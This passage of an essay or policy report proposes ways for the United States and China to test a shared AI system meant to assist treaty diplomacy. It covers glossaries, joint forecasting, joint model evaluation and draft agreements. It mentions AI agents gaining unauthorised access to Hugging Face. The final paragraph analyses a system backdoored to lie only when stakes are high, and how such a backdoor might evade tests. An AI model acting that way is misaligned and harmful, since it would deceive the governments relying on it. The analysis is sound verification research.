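To write a shared glossary, the system would have to propose definitions, which would give it more room to favour one side. Suppose it defined an AI incident as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer. That definition would include the nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. A definition that also covered harm done with open models would probably add more Chinese cases, since Chinese companies publish almost all their models. The governments could learn whether the system's proposals consistently shifted blame towards one country, but their comments on the drafts might reveal what worried them. If one government fought to leave out power grid failures, for example, the other might suspect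 that its rival had recently had one.

Weather and disaster forecasting would let both governments check the system against events that neither controls. If the system gave each of 50 typhoons a 70 per cent chance of reaching land, about 35 should do so. Joint forecasting would show whether the system was competent and whether both sides could keep it running, but it would show little about how the system would judge a treaty dispute. Detailed readings could reveal the position and quality of a country's sensors, and data on ocean temperature and salinity can help navies find submarines. The governments could limit these risks by using only data that their weather services already exchange.

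The two countries could also test one open model together. Each would run the same questions on its own copy, and they would compare the results. If the answers differed, the engineers could practice finding out why before a treaty depended on it. The main danger is that the tests could leak useful knowledge. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks could also be used to train that skill. It adds that interpretability research has occasionally led to more efficient AI designs. Bucknall and colleagues likewise rated joint evaluations among the harder areas for rivals to share. The countries could begin with a safer subject, such as how often the model invents facts.

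Drafting minor agreements, for example on rescuing fishermen, would be the first of these tasks to require the system to handle private information from both sides. Diplomats from a third country could score the drafts without knowing which side was which. A fair system would have less than a 1 per cent chance of favouring the United States in at least 28 of 40 drafts, so that result would be good evidence of bias. However, even a minor negotiation could reveal how quickly a government makes concessions or which officials it consults.

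A system rigged to give false answers only when something important is at stake might do all of this honestly. Each government could test for such rigging by mixing important-looking invented disputes into the routine work, without telling the other side which ones were invented. If each invented dispute had a 20 per cent chance of making a rigged system give a false answer that the experts caught, ten clean results would raise China's confidence that the system was not rigged from 50 to about 90 per cent. But if the rigging was a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of the invented disputes, China's confidence should stay at 50 per cent.
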